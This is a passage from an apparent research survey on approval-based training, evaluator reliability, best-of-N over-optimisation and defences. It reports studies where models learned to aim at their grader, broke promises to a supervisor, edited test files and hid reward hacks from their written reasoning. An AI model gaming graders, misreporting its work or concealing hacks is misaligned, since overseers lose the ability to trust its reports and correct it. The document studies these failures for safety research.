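An objection from 2022 goes beyond such practical problems. According to this argument, nobody should build an agent that aims for a high score from an evaluator. A good plan is only one way for such an agent to get that score. Any plan that makes the evaluator err in the agent's favour works just as well, so a more capable agent will become better at finding the evaluator's errors. It can do this without tampering with anything. Even if the evaluator is an imaginary person who thinks for a long time about each plan, the agent will still look for plans that would mislead that person.

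For example, a mother may want her child to work hard at school. If the child comes to care about working hard, greater intelligence helps them work better, but if they care only about whether she thinks they work hard, it helps them influence her judgement. At first both kinds of child behave alike, because the second can't yet fool her.

The danger grows with the number of plans the agent considers. Suppose one plan in a million would get an absurdly high score by mistake. An agent that picks the best of ten random plans has about one chance in 100,000 of choosing such a plan. One that searches through ten million is almost certain to find one, and then prefers it to every honest plan. Making the evaluator more accurate helps only if its remaining errors become rarer faster than the search expands. (How quickly real evaluators fail under this pressure is a matter for experiment.)

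This argument applies directly to Christiano's original design, in which the agent chooses actions by their expected approval. It applies less clearly to MONA, which uses approval as a training signal. The critics explicitly exempt the use of grades in training, because an agent that learns from grades needn't end up wanting them. For example, a child whose mother praises hard work may come to value the work itself. But MONA doesn't ensure this outcome, and nobody has shown whether approval training tends to make agents value the work or the approval.

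The critics also concede that the problem is mild when the agent has few options. An agent in a web shop that can only click one of a dozen buttons has little chance of fooling anyone with a single click. A 750-word research plan like those Goel and colleagues reward also counts as one step, but it leaves far more room for persuasion. Both sides therefore have reason to prefer small steps. Defenders of approval add that it is harder to fool a person about one step than about the result of several weeks' work. They also note that some tasks offer no good behaviour to copy and no reliable outcome to measure, which leaves only a learned judgement to optimise.

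### Doubts about short horizons

Richard Ngo, whose 2020 critique of myopic training Farquhar and colleagues cite, questions whether myopia adds any safety at all. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, one can write down an ordinary reward,

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

for which the best long-term policy is exactly the one that myopically maximises approval. Here $s'$ is the state that follows the action. If the two kinds of training can favour the same policy, it is hard to see how one could be inherently safer.

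Part of the answer is that the conversion formula cancels whatever an earlier step would have gained from a later one. Suppose an overseer gives no approval for blocking the camera, but mistakenly gives 1 point for the push that follows. An ordinary agent that adds up these scores gets 1 point for the sequence. Under the converted reward (without discounting, and with nothing to gain afterwards), blocking the camera scores −1 and the push scores +1, for a total of 0. Designers who use the unconverted scores with a long horizon don't have this protection, as the loan and programming experiments show.

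Ngo also argues that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking. If the overseer approves of actions because they will be useful later, an agent that plans far ahead can predict the approval better. Defenders of myopic training accept this but argue that a small error in an ordinary reward can let a catastrophic strategy earn a high reward, whereas an agent trained on approval will carry out such a strategy only if the overseer keeps approving of the steps. Ngo replies that an overseer who wants useful results will approve of many steps that give the agent more influence.

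Ngo's strongest point is that rewarding approval makes the overseer's job harder. An ordinary trainer can wait for the reply to an agent's email before deciding whether the email was good, while an overseer who scores by approval has to decide at once. An overseer who tries to predict the effects in detail may also be influenced by them. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and if the imagined book is persuasive, the first paragraph gets a higher score. Defenders answer that help from other AI systems may make the overseer more capable than the agent it judges.

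As a compromise, the overseer could watch the whole attempt before rating each action separately. This would restore much of the missing information, but it would also let the agent's later actions influence the ratings of its earlier ones.

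## Whether judging a plan is easier than making one

An overseer in MONA has to approve an action before its results are known. Farquhar and colleagues think this is feasible because judging a plan is easier than making and executing one. Most of the methods described so far rely on some version of that premise. Support for it comes partly from everyday experience, since far more people can recognise a good novel than can write one, and partly from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require.

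### The argument from complexity theory

In *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* (1972), Richard Karp showed that a fast method for any one of 21 problems would give a fast method for all of them. One of these problems asks for a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, using only existing roads. With 50 towns, there are about $6 \times 10^{62}$ possible orders, but checking a proposed trip takes only 50 look-ups. Nobody knows a method that finds such a trip quickly on every map. If the unproved conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no such method exists, and checking a solution to these problems is easier than finding one.

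Unlike the map, a plan for an agent doesn't contain everything needed to check it, because its success depends on how the environment will respond. Making the plan requires searching through alternatives and predicting what each would lead to. Judging it requires only predicting what that plan would lead to. Judging is therefore much easier than planning when the search is the hard part, but hardly easier when the prediction is the hard part.

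When an agent can check every option, the number of options limits how much harder it is to find a good one than to judge one. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves. Anyone who could reliably tell whether a given move wins could find a winning move by checking all 30, so finding one takes at most 30 times as much work as judging one. The same reasoning applies to an agent choosing among a dozen buttons on a web page. There are far too many possible 750-word research plans to check them all, so the gap could be larger there.

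Moni Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier than Generation* (1996) is about learning probability distributions, although its title sounds like a general claim that judging is easier than making. In this setting, a generator produces new examples with the right frequencies, and an evaluator calculates how probable a given example is. Kearns and colleagues had shown in 1994 that for some distributions, learning a generator is feasible but learning an evaluator is not. Naor constructed distributions for which the reverse holds. Either task can therefore be harder, depending on the distribution. Neither result is about judging how good an example is.

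### When good plans are rare

Even an evaluator with fairly low error rates can be wrong about most of what it accepts. Suppose 5 percent of an agent's attempts succeed, and the evaluator accepts 80 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 40 of the 50 successes and 190 of the 950 failures. Only 40 of the 230 accepted attempts, or 17 percent, are successes. If half the attempts succeeded, 80 percent of the accepted ones would be successes.

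In general, if a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, and the evaluator accepts a fraction $t$ of the successes and $f$ of the failures, then

$$\frac{\text{accepted successes}}{\text{accepted failures}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}.$$

In the example, $t/f$ is 4, which raises the odds that an accepted attempt succeeded from 1:19 to 4:19. Even odds would require a ratio of 19, so an evaluator that accepts 80 percent of the successes would have to accept no more than about 4 percent of the failures. Harder tasks have fewer successful attempts and therefore need a better evaluator, even if each attempt is no harder to judge.

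One could pass the accepted attempts to more evaluators. If these had the same error rates and erred independently, a second evaluator would raise the share of successes among accepted attempts to 46 percent and a third would raise it to 77 percent, but the three together would reject about half of all successful attempts. Real evaluators often make the same mistakes as each other, so the gain would be smaller.

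### Better than chance, or good enough to trust

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, give the premise a form that one can test. Let $Q(x,y)$ be the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A model writes $N$ answers and picks the one it considers best, $y_{i^*}$. It has a generation–verification gap if, for some $N$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Q(x, y_{i^*})\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,Q(x, y)\,] > 0,$$

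where $y$ is a single answer. In other words, the model's choice has to be better on average than a random one.

That is a low standard. The evaluator in the example meets it, because picking at random from the attempts it accepts raises the success rate from 5 to 17 percent. This helps someone who can tolerate many failures, as in a simulated shop, but is little help in deciding whether to start a medical trial, because more than four in five of the approved plans would fail.

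Motwani and colleagues looked for a gap between writing and judging in short fiction. Two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each compared their own stories in pairs and kept the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, used as the measure of quality, rated the chosen stories above single attempts more than half the time, even when the model had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model.

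The gap was also large enough to use in training. A frozen copy of the 4B model compared stories written by the copy being trained, starting with one criterion and adding another every 100 steps. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's in 70.5 percent of comparisons. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model won 73.9 percent of comparisons with the original, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5 percent. So the outcome of training depends on how a developer uses a model's judgement, as well as on the judgement itself. But a story contains everything a reader needs to judge it, so these results are weak evidence about plans that depend on the environment's response.

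The gap can also close or reverse. In *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), the researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. With further training, most learned to do both and the gap closed. Later training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the answers faster than the ability to recognise them.

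The result reversed when Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version. The models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. An evaluator of research plans could plausibly make the same mistake and approve a method that newer work has replaced, but the experiment covered only single facts.

The size of the gap also depends on the wrong answers used in the test. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. The artificial failures in ARMAP's training pairs raise the same problem.

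### What the evaluator has to go on

For agents, the answer seems to depend mostly on what the evaluator has besides the plan. When the evaluator has an exact check, Karp's argument applies almost unchanged. A few lines of code can verify a solution to the Game of 24, and hidden tests can verify a software repair, however long the solution took to find.

Judging is also easier when the grader has information that the planner lacks, but someone has to supply that information. Goel and colleagues' grader has an advantage over the planner because of its rubric, whose criteria were extracted by models from scientists' original papers. That advantage doesn't show that judging is easier than planning when both models have the same information.

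An evaluator with the record of a finished attempt does not have to predict how the environment will respond, but it can still misread the record. The best evaluator on Plan-RewardBench chose the better trajectory only 70 percent of the time. ARMAP's comparison of a trained evaluator with a trained policy is also relevant, but the two did not have the same number of attempts.

Judging a plan is hardest when the evaluator has only the plan, as is true for MONA's overseer and anyone who reviews a research proposal.

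### Judging from the plan alone

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether the experiments in 1,099 machine-learning proposals could properly test their hypotheses. They extracted the proposals from papers submitted to a large conference, removed the results and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. They left out papers with middling scores.

With a standard prompt, the models approved 91.8 percent of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0 percent of the unsound ones. The ratio $t/f$ is only 1.24, so approval is very weak evidence that a proposal is sound. If one proposal in 20 were sound, only 6 percent of the approved proposals would be sound.

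A stricter prompt instructed the models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. The share of unsound proposals they approved fell to 19.9 percent, but they now approved only 36.2 percent of the sound ones. If one proposal in 20 were sound, about 9 percent of the approved proposals would be sound.

The wording affected individual models very differently:

| Model and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
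|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% |

GPT-5.4 distinguished good proposals from bad ones fairly well until the strict prompt made it reject everything. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the strict prompt. Part of the problem is therefore the threshold a model uses for accepting a proposal, and not only its ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. An engineer could use labelled examples to choose the prompt, or ask the model to compare proposals instead of accepting or rejecting each one.

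The labels came from conference reviewers who had read the full papers and may have marked some down for their results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models received. The models still approved 64.8 percent of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study can't show how often experts would have agreed.

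In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found low agreement between researchers about which of two research proposals was better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, in groups of three that answered the same question. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in 53 percent of cases, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

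The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the two researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Agreement rose to 68 percent where the researcher reported strong confidence, but was still only 49 percent over all judgements. Discussion therefore seems to have helped the researchers recognise which of their judgements were reliable more than it improved their judgements in general.

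For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time, and the others scored within the range expected from guessing.

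One of those other models was Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the proposals. It showed no detectable ability to pick out the proposals researchers preferred, so there is no sign of a gap by Motwani and colleagues' definition. The test is too small to rule one out, though, because each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points.

Fable 5 scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting and did better with more reasoning. Much of its remaining error came from pairs of proposals that answered the same question. It was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60 percent, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Both the researchers and the models had been told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often relied on this anyway. When Baig and colleagues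 removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 points.

The comparison between 60 and 77 percent favours the researchers, because they had talked to a colleague, which the models could not do, and because the test contains only pairs that at least one researcher found clear. Neither side studied the proposals for long. The researchers had about ten minutes for each, including the discussion.

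Doing well on other tasks doesn't seem to be enough. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count them among the leading models on general agent tests.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had almost every plan carried out. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single agent and once as a team of several copies. For each paper, the models proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, and three models judged the results.

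The models were good at making plans. The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and the four larger models averaged about three of these in every five. When the models ranked their experiments, their first choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. A model may well write its best idea first, in which case it has already judged its ideas before ranking them.

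A second comparison is more encouraging for separate evaluators. Kanke gave a fresh copy of each model only the paper and the five proposals, without the planner's search results, notes or code. The copy's forecasts and first choice were about as accurate as the planner's. An evaluator may therefore lose little by skipping the planner's background reading.

### Choosing with results in between

Models do much better when they can see the result of one experiment before choosing the next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave them eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The model under test described an experiment, and a fixed coding agent ran it and reported the score. The model could then propose another, until it had used 40 hours on one graphics processor.

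Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. They compared the models with the best expert attempt. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model used its experimental compute twice as efficiently. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks.

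An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, scored near chance on TASTE but was about as efficient as the best expert (1.12 times) on four of TasteVal's tasks. The tests differ in subject, and only TASTE is scored against other people's preferences. TasteVal also gives the model a clear score after each experiment, so after a bad choice the model loses a few hours but learns something. Someone writing a research proposal gets no such score before the project begins.

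To find out how much the score matters, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on those four tasks and told the models only roughly what counted as success. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Both models tried to replace the score by building their own tests. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with experts who also lacked it.

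Jaffe and Sherburn also tested foresight by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the description of each one and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation alone gives an error of at least 0.21. The models' error was about halfway between these two figures. They could therefore predict a good deal, but they still needed to run the experiments.

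The models were also worse than the experts at judging what a result meant. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Opus 5.5's lead over the experts is therefore stronger evidence of skill at proposing and testing ideas than of skill at evaluating them.

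### An experiment that would settle it

The premise compares two abilities, but most of these studies measure only one. SoundnessBench and TASTE don't test how well the judges would plan, and TasteVal doesn't test how well the planners would judge someone else's plans before seeing any results.

A decisive experiment would have the same model write several plans for each task and rank them before any are carried out. A fixed agent would then carry out every plan, and the researchers would compare the success rate of the model's top-ranked plan with that of an average plan, the first plan it wrote, and the best plan in the set. They would also have to let the model use the same amount of computation to improve a single plan. If that works as well as writing several and choosing one, a separate round of judging isn't worthwhile, even if the model judges better than chance.

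Kanke's study has the first half of this design. It lacks the comparison at equal cost, and other models made the final judgement of value. Success also depended on thresholds that the planners set themselves. Four plans proposed testing the same idea, and the reviewers considered all four results supportive. Three of the plans required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. A better test would fix one measure of success for all plans in advance.

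The test would also need more than Kanke's 83 sets of plans, which came from only seven papers. If the plan written first were the best in its set 30 percent of the time, and the plan the model ranked first were the best 40 percent of the time, reliably detecting the difference would take a few hundred sets.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses a similar design for single steps. A judge reads the task and the record so far, then chooses between two possible next steps. A separate filter uses the rest of both attempts and their scores to determine whether one step led to a better outcome. Another filter compares the two steps without any context to identify pairs that are too easy.

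Experiments of this kind are practical when each plan takes about an hour to carry out. Kanke's executor had at most 45 minutes per experiment. Running a few hundred sets of five projects that each last a year would be infeasible, so researchers would have to extrapolate from shorter plans.

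## Whether a high-scoring plan works

People can carry out a plan for answering a trivia question in minutes, so researchers can have them follow thousands of such plans and compare the results with expectations. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Planorama, an interface in which 126 people answered multi-step questions with the help of plans from language models.

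### Plans that people followed

Planorama has 300 questions, half of them school maths problems and half trivia questions that take several look-ups. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, supplied two plans for each question. The plans differ in strategy and detail and never reveal the answer.

In each round, a user read the question and both plans and picked the plan that seemed more likely to help. The program then chose one of the two plans at random, regardless of the user's pick, and showed it to the user one step at a time. Users had a calculator for maths, a web search for trivia, and 180 seconds. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions.

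A helpful plan, by the study's definition, leads to a correct first answer in little time. Simple averages would mix up the plan's quality with the skill of whoever happened to get it, so Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each user $j$ has a skill $\theta_j$. Each combination $i$ of question and plan has a difficulty $\beta_i$ and a number $\gamma_i$ for how sharply it separates strong users from weak ones. In simplified form,

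$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big),$$

and a similar equation makes correct answers faster when skill exceeds difficulty. Of two plans for the same question, the more helpful is the one with the lower $\beta$. If $\gamma$ is 1, a user with a skill of 1 succeeds 73 percent of the time with a plan of difficulty 0 and 62 percent of the time with one of difficulty 0.5.

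The table shows how often each predictor picked the plan that helped users more.

| Predictor | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Preference of most users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Preference of GPT-4o | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Results of a GPT-4o agent that followed both plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

With 150 questions per subject, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so users' preferences were not measurably better than chance at identifying the plan that helped them. The reward models agreed with what users preferred more often than with what helped them. In 57 to 65 percent of cases, the reward models picked the plan with which the agent did less well.

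These figures probably understate somewhat how well the judges did. Each plan had only about seven executions, so the helpfulness labels contain errors, and even a perfect judge would disagree with some of them. But those errors don't affect another result, that users were about as accurate and as fast with the plan they had preferred as with the one they had rejected. The program assigned plans at random, so users who could recognise what helped them should have done better with the plan they preferred.

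Simple features of the text explained 12 to 14 percent of the variation in users' preferences and 37 to 58 percent in models' preferences, but at most 5 percent in what helped users. Users preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps, which was partly justified because shorter plans did help with trivia. Models favored plans that repeated words from the question, as did users in trivia.

Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 pairs in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. One trivia question asked about the notable works of the director Andrew Stanton. Users preferred a plan that told them to look for his "biggest box office hit" to one that said "major films". Five users typed the first phrase into the search tool and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a box office flop. In a basketball problem, users preferred a plan that added up a whole season's points before dividing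 by the number of games. That plan was correct, but only 30 percent of the people who followed it got the answer. Everyone who followed the other plan, which worked per game and kept the numbers small, got it right.

Such failures are hard to foresee because the fault lies in how the plan meets a search engine or a hurried person. In 100 failed attempts at the least helpful plans, the most common problem was a valid step that the user or agent carried out badly. A grader who checks only whether each step is correct would miss most of these. (All the plans had passed a manual check, so the judges had few gross errors to find. They might have done better on a mixture of good and hopeless plans.)

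### Research ideas that people carried out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran a similar test on projects that take weeks. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea for a project on prompting language models. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, which four or five reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from. Other experts had scored the same ideas on the same scale, from 1 to 10, before anyone tried them.

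| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored well ahead at first but ended up behind. With only 43 projects, their final deficit could be due to chance, but the difference in how far the two groups' scores fell is statistically significant on all four measures. Within each group, the scores before and after were mostly weakly correlated, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

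Judging by their comments, one reason may be that many reviewers had assumed the proposed method would work, since they had no results to go on. Once they had results, they also noticed missing baselines and high computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned before. Reviewers had praised some AI ideas for ambitious studies with human raters, which the researchers then replaced with cheaper automatic scoring. Leaving out the six projects where this happened did not change the conclusion.

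The final scores are still opinions, though about results, and noise in a few reviewers' scores would weaken any correlation. Even so, the study is a reason for caution about Goel and colleagues' finding that experts preferred their tuned model's plans. Those experts judged which plan would bring better results if implemented "to the word", and that kind of forecast went wrong for AI ideas in this study. Repeating the check is expensive. Si and colleagues' researchers worked about 4,400 hours, which comes to over $110,000 at the study's rates of pay, before reviews and computing.

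Newer models imitate expert opinion well. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.57 between pairs of experts, although it did less well on soundness. But a model that agrees with experts also shares their errors about what will work and their habits of judgment. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts preferred the longer of two proposals in 53 to 59 percent of comparisons between similarly rated systems, whereas Planorama's users preferred brevity.

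*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found models pick the better of two ideas more often than chance. The practical question is then how much a weak but real connection between score and success helps someone who generates many plans and keeps the one with the highest score.

### What a weak correlation buys

In the simplest case, a plan's true quality $G$ and its score $P$ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have correlation $\rho$. One can then write

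$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z,$$

where $Z$ is everything about the plan's quality that the score misses. $Z$ is independent of $P$, so picking the plan with the highest score does nothing to select for it, and it averages zero for the chosen plan. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\, \mathbb{E}[\max(P_1, \dots, P_N)].$$

The highest of ten independent standard normal numbers is 1.54 on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten plans therefore improves quality by an average of 1.54 standard deviations with a perfect evaluator, and by 0.77 with one that has $\rho = 0.5$. The second evaluator still gives its chosen plan an average score of 1.54, which is twice the plan's actual average quality.

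| Plans to choose from | Gain with $\rho = 1$ | Gain with $\rho = 0.8$ | Gain with $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |

Improving the evaluator is usually more efficient than generating more plans. An evaluator with $\rho = 0.5$ needs roughly 570 plans to match what a perfect evaluator gets from ten. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) prove the formula in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. They also give a shortcut, $N^{1/\rho^2}$, but warn that it holds only for very large $N$. Here it would give 10,000 plans.

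The formula also gives the gain from choosing plans with a model that agrees with experts. Suppose expert scores have a correlation of 0.3 with success, and a model's scores are related to success only through what they share with the experts' scores. If the model's scores have a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, as in *InsightPro*, their correlation with success is $0.59 \times 0.3 \approx 0.18$. Choosing the plan the model scores highest out of ten then gains 0.27 standard deviations.

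### When more search makes things worse

In this model, a larger search always helps a little, provided that $\rho$ is positive. With a real evaluator, a larger search can hurt, because the correlation describes all plans, while the search selects from only the few with the highest scores. If those few include bad plans that exploit a flaw in the evaluator, searching more plans finds more of them. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as they optimised against a fixed reward model, its scores kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

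When an evaluator is imperfect, giving it more candidates can eventually lead to a worse choice. Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced this effect with tiny programs made of six arithmetic operations, whose true quality can be measured by running them. Their evaluator was a crude statistical model that used only a program's length and which operations it contained. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen program's true score (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.08, peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.83. In a larger set of about ten billion possible programs, the evaluator's choices stopped improving but did not get worse.

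The correlation poorly predicted how well a given evaluator would do. In the larger set, with 4,096 candidates, an evaluator with $\rho$ near 0.5 achieved about 32 percent of what a perfect evaluator did, while the formula implies 50 percent. Language models that judged ordinary programming solutions achieved 74 percent with 32 candidates, although their correlation was only about 0.12. They apparently put good solutions near the top even though their scores fitted poorly elsewhere. A version of the formula that uses ranks instead of raw scores predicted these results much better.

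An evaluator can overrate a solution even when nobody tries to fool it. Reddy M and Karmakar searched through honest attempts for the judge's mistakes and found solutions that the judge overrated by 0.53. Instructing a model to write solutions that would impress the judge did not raise the judge's scores. The search result agrees with the 2022 objection to agents that aim for a high score from an evaluator.

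Unlike best-of-N, training changes which plans the policy produces. Each update makes high-scoring plans more common, and after enough updates the plans may no longer resemble those the evaluator was tested on. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a policy with GRPO against a fixed reward model, the scores it gave rose while the reward from running the programs fell by 90 percent.

### Learning to aim at the grader

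A policy under training might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce that. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a policy behaves like one that aims to do the task itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two kinds of policy by changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

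They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy writes the first kind of loop, then

$$R(\text{grader likes it, users don't}) - R(\text{users like it, grader doesn't})$$

is positive for a model that sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two against each other, because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may conclude that users share it.

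Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning of a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, how often the models sided with each changed little over training.

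In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can then finish its task only by using that tool. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned the opposite. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A test about falsified reports had the same pattern.

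The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The trend was weaker on some of the coding tests, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. The evidence also concerns training on outcomes, so it doesn't show what models would learn from MONA-style approval. Still, the trend is a plausible result of rewarding a model on many different tasks, since working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) formalizes this kind of reasoning and predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours such general strategies.

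The 9 percent figure is awkward for anyone who relies on scores, because a developer who tested the late snapshot while it believed that honesty earned reward would have found it fairly honest.

### A penalty on written reasoning

An incident at Google shows how a score can improve while the behaviour behind it gets worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes its main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

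Features typical of hacked solutions became 26 percent more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. An evaluator that counted terms related to reward hacking would have reported a large improvement, because those terms became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning.

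In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The quoted figures don't show whether it also caused the extra hacking, which may just result from training a policy for a long time on a score that it can hack. Google gives the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

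### Defences

The obvious defence is to keep labelling new plans as the policy changes, which Christiano and colleagues had to do for Pong. In Reddy M and Karmakar's GRPO experiment, retraining the reward model on real results for 10 percent of the programs kept the true reward at six times the level reached with the fixed model. Using a language model's verdicts instead, for the same number of updates, worked less well.

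The choice of plans to label also matters. In the experiments with small programs, labelling the plans the evaluator currently ranked highest took about a tenth as many labels as labelling random ones, because the harmful errors are among the top-ranked plans. Rescaling the scores so that they are right on average doesn't help best-of-N, since the same plan still scores highest.

**Checks against execution.** Running the program was the only evaluator whose results kept improving with more search. But agents are judged by a particular test, which they can often access, so Reddy M and Karmakar are too optimistic about agents when they conclude that reality is the only reward nobody can game. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files.

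The habit seems to have spread beyond the tests. On short Python tasks, one of these models, based on gpt-oss-120b, followed the grader's supposed preference about loops by a margin of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the other, based on Kimi K2.5, the margin rose from 2 to 15 points. An execution check therefore needs files that the agent cannot change. For a year-long research plan, the check also comes too late to be useful in training.

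Hiding the rubric keeps an agent from copying the criteria into its plan. This precaution is justified because the o3 snapshots opened or searched for the grading script in up to a third of attempts on some tests. But a model can still guess the criteria. Højmark and colleagues cite early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to suit. Goel and colleagues' planner never had access to its rubrics, and its plans still became more and more complicated.

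**Several evaluators.** Averaging $k$ evaluators cancels some of their errors. If each has correlation $\rho$ with true quality, and the errors of any two have correlation $c$, the average has correlation

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)\,\dfrac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}}.$$

Three evaluators with $\rho = 0.5$ and independent errors have a combined $\rho$ of 0.71, which raises the gain from choosing the best-scored of ten plans from 0.77 to 1.09 standard deviations. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined $\rho$ is only 0.58 and the gain is 0.89. Evaluators of different kinds therefore help more than copies of one. WorkForge combines two kinds, coded checks and a model judge. Planorama's six reward models, in contrast, shared an error, since all six preferred plans with which the agent did less well.

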